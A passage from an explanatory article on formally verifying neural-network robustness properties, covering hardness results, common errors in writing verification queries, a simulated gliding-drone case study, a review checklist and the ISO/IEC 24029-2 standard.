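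Second, the properties are as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Each clause in the puzzle lists three variables, some of them negated, and the task is to make at least one of the three true in every clause. For a puzzle with n clauses, Wurm builds a network that outputs 0 when all its inputs are ½. If the puzzle has a solution, the network can output n; otherwise, its output never exceeds n − 1. Deciding whether the output can move by more than n − ½ therefore determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

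Wurm reuses this network for the Lipschitz condition with L = 2n − 1, but the printed proof has an error. The eight different clauses on three variables cannot all be satisfied at once, so the condition should hold with L = 15. However, when all three inputs are 0.75, a distance of 0.25 from the centre, the network outputs 5.5, which is above the condition's limit of 3.75. The result is still correct, because the Lipschitz condition with L = 0 is the same as a distance bound with δ = 0, and Wurm shows separately that such a bound is as hard to check as class agreement.

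The small classifier gives a concrete example of Wurm's conversion of a distance bound into class agreement. Around (1, 1), where the logits are (4, 3, 1), a maximum-norm bound of δ = 0.5 leads to a network with seven outputs:

(z₁ − 4, z₂ − 3, z₃ − 1, 4 − z₁, 3 − z₂, 1 − z₃, 0.5),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the original logits. The bound holds exactly when none of the first six outputs exceeds the seventh. At (1.1, 1.1) the outputs are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, so the seventh is on top. With δ = 0.3 the first output would overtake it. With δ = 0.4 they tie, so whether the property holds depends on the inequality. Wurm's definition requires a movement below δ, while the construction also allows a movement of exactly δ.

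Wurm's argument about linear inequalities doesn't work for the Euclidean norm, because the ball adds a quadratic condition even when the state of every ReLU unit is known. For class agreement, finding the nearest violation with known ReLU states is still a convex quadratic problem, which can be solved efficiently. For a Euclidean output-distance bound, the problem isn't convex, because the outputs that violate the bound lie outside a ball and don't form a convex set.

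### What verifiers manage in practice

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, ran for the sixth time in 2025. Its benchmarks come from the community, so the share that verifiers solve is a poor estimate of how a new project would fare. Some benchmarks allow only tiny perturbations, such as the change of 1/255 per pixel mentioned earlier. Size also limits what verifiers can solve, and most of the ImageNet instances that Afzal and colleagues took from past competitions timed out.

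A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes. Splitting the calculation over two graphics processors cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But on one MNIST network with several layers, it changed the bounds by as much as 792, far too much to prove anything useful. A second method, which splits only the storage of the weights, left the bounds unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of the peak memory on wide networks. A proof may therefore fail because of how the verifier was run, not because of the network.

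### How the written property drifts from the intended one

The radius in the query must be on the same scale as the network's inputs. Suppose pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, and the software divides them by their standard deviation of 0.25 before the network receives them. The radius in the query must then be about 0.125. A query that uses 0.031 checks a ball with only a quarter of the intended radius.

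A query with the wrong scale can still give the expected answer. Suppose the small classifier receives sensor readings divided by 100, and the readings may vary between 80 and 120. The correct bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. If someone writes 80 and 120 instead, the query is still unsatisfiable, because class 1 leads by at least 40 on that square, but the classifier never receives inputs in that range.

Many people number classes from one, while VNN-LIB numbers outputs from zero. Suppose the property at ε = 0.5 is that class 2 must never be the top class. Someone who writes Y[2] for class 2 has forbidden class 3 instead. That query is unsatisfiable, even though class 2 is the top class at (0.5, 1.5). VNN-LIB 2.0 also matches declared inputs to those in the network file by their order, so swapping two inputs of the same shape causes no error message.

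The property in Vehicle's tutorial requires the correct digit to score strictly higher than every other digit. The CAISAR example with two networks in a chain requires only that the chosen class score at least as high as every other class, which permits ties. The violation of a strict property must be written with a non-strict inequality, and vice versa.

**Omitted preprocessing.** Software outside the network often rescales or crops the input, and VNN-LIB has no way to record this. Alberti and colleagues warn that the proof then concerns a different program from the one specified. One solution is to add the preprocessing to the network file as extra layers, as Kessler and colleagues did for rescaling.

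Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round when they run it. At ε = 0.33333333, the small classifier's lead falls to 0.00000001. Its scores are near 3.3, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so the computed scores may tie even though the proof is correct for exact numbers. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the type "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding, while "float32" requires an answer that is valid for 32-bit arithmetic.

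### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues studied a simulated drone a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A network with six inputs and eleven hidden units steers its glide along a straight line by shifting its centre of mass. The network outputs a number instead of a class, but the same robustness conditions apply.

The pitch angle ranges from −0.93 to −0.07 and the horizontal position from 0.48 to 41.7, so a change of 0.1 is 12% of the pitch range but only 0.2% of the position range. Kessler and colleagues therefore rescaled the inputs before using a single radius for all of them.

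They defined robustness as the Lipschitz condition and trained one network to satisfy it. The formula given to the verifier, Marabou, couldn't include the distance between the two inputs, so they checked that the output changes by at most L/ε within a ball of radius ε. They acknowledge that this property is weaker and amounts to an ordinary distance bound with δ = L/ε.

The checked property bounds the output distance by L/ε, which is much weaker than it needed to be, because the Lipschitz condition gives the bound δ = Lε. With L and ε both at 0.01, the Lipschitz bound is 0.0001, while the checked property allows the output to move by 1. A smaller ball already makes the property easier to satisfy, and dividing by ε makes it easier still by loosening the bound as the ball shrinks.

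The table shows the results for the network with Lipschitz training, at the two largest radii.

| ε | L | Movement allowed in the check | Movement implied by the Lipschitz condition | Training points verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 23.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0% |
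| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 100% |

Every entry with an allowed movement of 1 or more is 100%, whatever the radius. If the output was rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 like the inputs, such a bound excludes almost nothing.

The printed code departs from the definition in two other ways. It limits the change in only one direction, and it compares the perturbed output with the value recorded in the training data instead of the network's own output at that point. A network that fits the training data badly would fail the check even if its output never changed.

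For the network with ordinary training, the results for three of the four settings at ε = 0.01 are blank because Marabou timed out before checking 100 points. The network's size alone is unlikely to explain the timeouts, since it has only eleven hidden units, or twenty-two when doubled to compare two runs.

Another property from Kessler and colleagues requires the network to pitch the drone down whenever it is at least a distance y above the line. They searched for the smallest y at which the verifier could prove this and reported it, which is more informative than reporting only that the property was verified. The smallest y was 46 with ordinary training and 30 with Lipschitz training, which they call too wide to be useful.

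### A review procedure

These checks take little time compared with a large verification run. The expected results are for the small classifier around (1, 1).

1. **Confirm that the precondition is satisfiable.** Remove the output assertion and run the query, which should now be satisfiable. Then check that the reference input meets the precondition, in exactly the form in which the network receives it.
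2. **Test a network that is known to violate the property.** Adding 0.5 to the second logit reduces the smallest lead over class 2 from 0.4 to −0.1, so the query at ε = 0.2 must become satisfiable. Adding 2.5 to the third logit must have the same effect for class 3. Test each rival class separately.
3. **Enlarge ε until the property fails.** The result should change between 0.33 and 0.34. For a real network nobody knows the limit in advance, but an attack gives an upper bound on it. If the verifier claims a proof at a radius where an attack has already succeeded, something is wrong.
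4. **Replay counterexamples in the deployed system.** Convert each one back to real units and run it through all the preprocessing. If the failure doesn't recur, look for a translation error or a rounding effect. An image with fractional pixel values, for instance, may lose its effect when a camera format rounds them. Run some ordinary inputs through both the verified file and the deployed system as well, and compare the outputs.
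5. **Report timeouts as unknown.** Do the same when the verifier runs out of memory or crashes. Give the number of properties proved, violated and unknown, along with the time limit, the verifier, the number type and the versions of VNN-LIB and ONNX.

The table lists some mistakes in the query at ε = 0.2 and the check that reveals each one. The correct result is "unsatisfiable".

| Mistake | Result | What reveals it |
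|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper bounds swapped | Unsatisfiable | The precondition alone is unsatisfiable (step 1) |
| Bounds of 80 and 120 instead of 0.8 and 1.2 | Unsatisfiable | The reference input (1, 1) fails the precondition (step 1) |
| "And" instead of "or" in the violation | Unsatisfiable | The network with the raised second logit still passes (step 2) |
| Class 3 left out of the violation | Unsatisfiable | The network with the raised third logit still passes (step 2) |
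| Radius a hundred times too small | Unsatisfiable | The property fails at a stated ε of about 33 instead of 0.33 (step 3) |
| Y[1] used for the score of class 1 | Satisfiable | The reported input (1, 1) gets the right class in the deployed system (step 4) |

Only the last mistake produces a counterexample. The others look like successful proofs, so a team that investigates only failures would miss them. In the drone study, one property passed for every distance tested, and Kessler and colleagues took this to mean that it was easy to prove. Step 1 would show whether any input met the property's precondition.

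### ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out a method for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, so class agreement and output-distance bounds are both stability properties.

The ISO standard requires ("shall") anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs to express a stability property. It also requires that clearly defined attributes, such as the size of a face in pixels or the maximum length of a sentence, determine the domain of inputs. The 2022 draft stated only that a domain needs such attributes to be of practical use. The standard recommends ("should") that the robustness specification set limits on the attributes and that the training data represent the inputs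 expected in use.

The standard allows two forms of stability property. One fixes a threshold and has a yes-or-no answer, like the query at ε = 0.2. The other involves finding the largest stable domain, like the search for the ε at which the property fails. Stability properties should apply only where the expected behaviour is regular, which excludes chaotic systems.

The standard uses "bounded domain" to mean a domain with finitely many objects, such as all 8-bit images of a given size. The square around (1, 1) doesn't meet this definition because it contains infinitely many points, although it is bounded in the usual mathematical sense. A proof over all real numbers between two limits still covers every 8-bit value between them, apart from rounding in the network's own arithmetic.

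The first edition of the standard appeared in August 2023. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a review is due by 2028.
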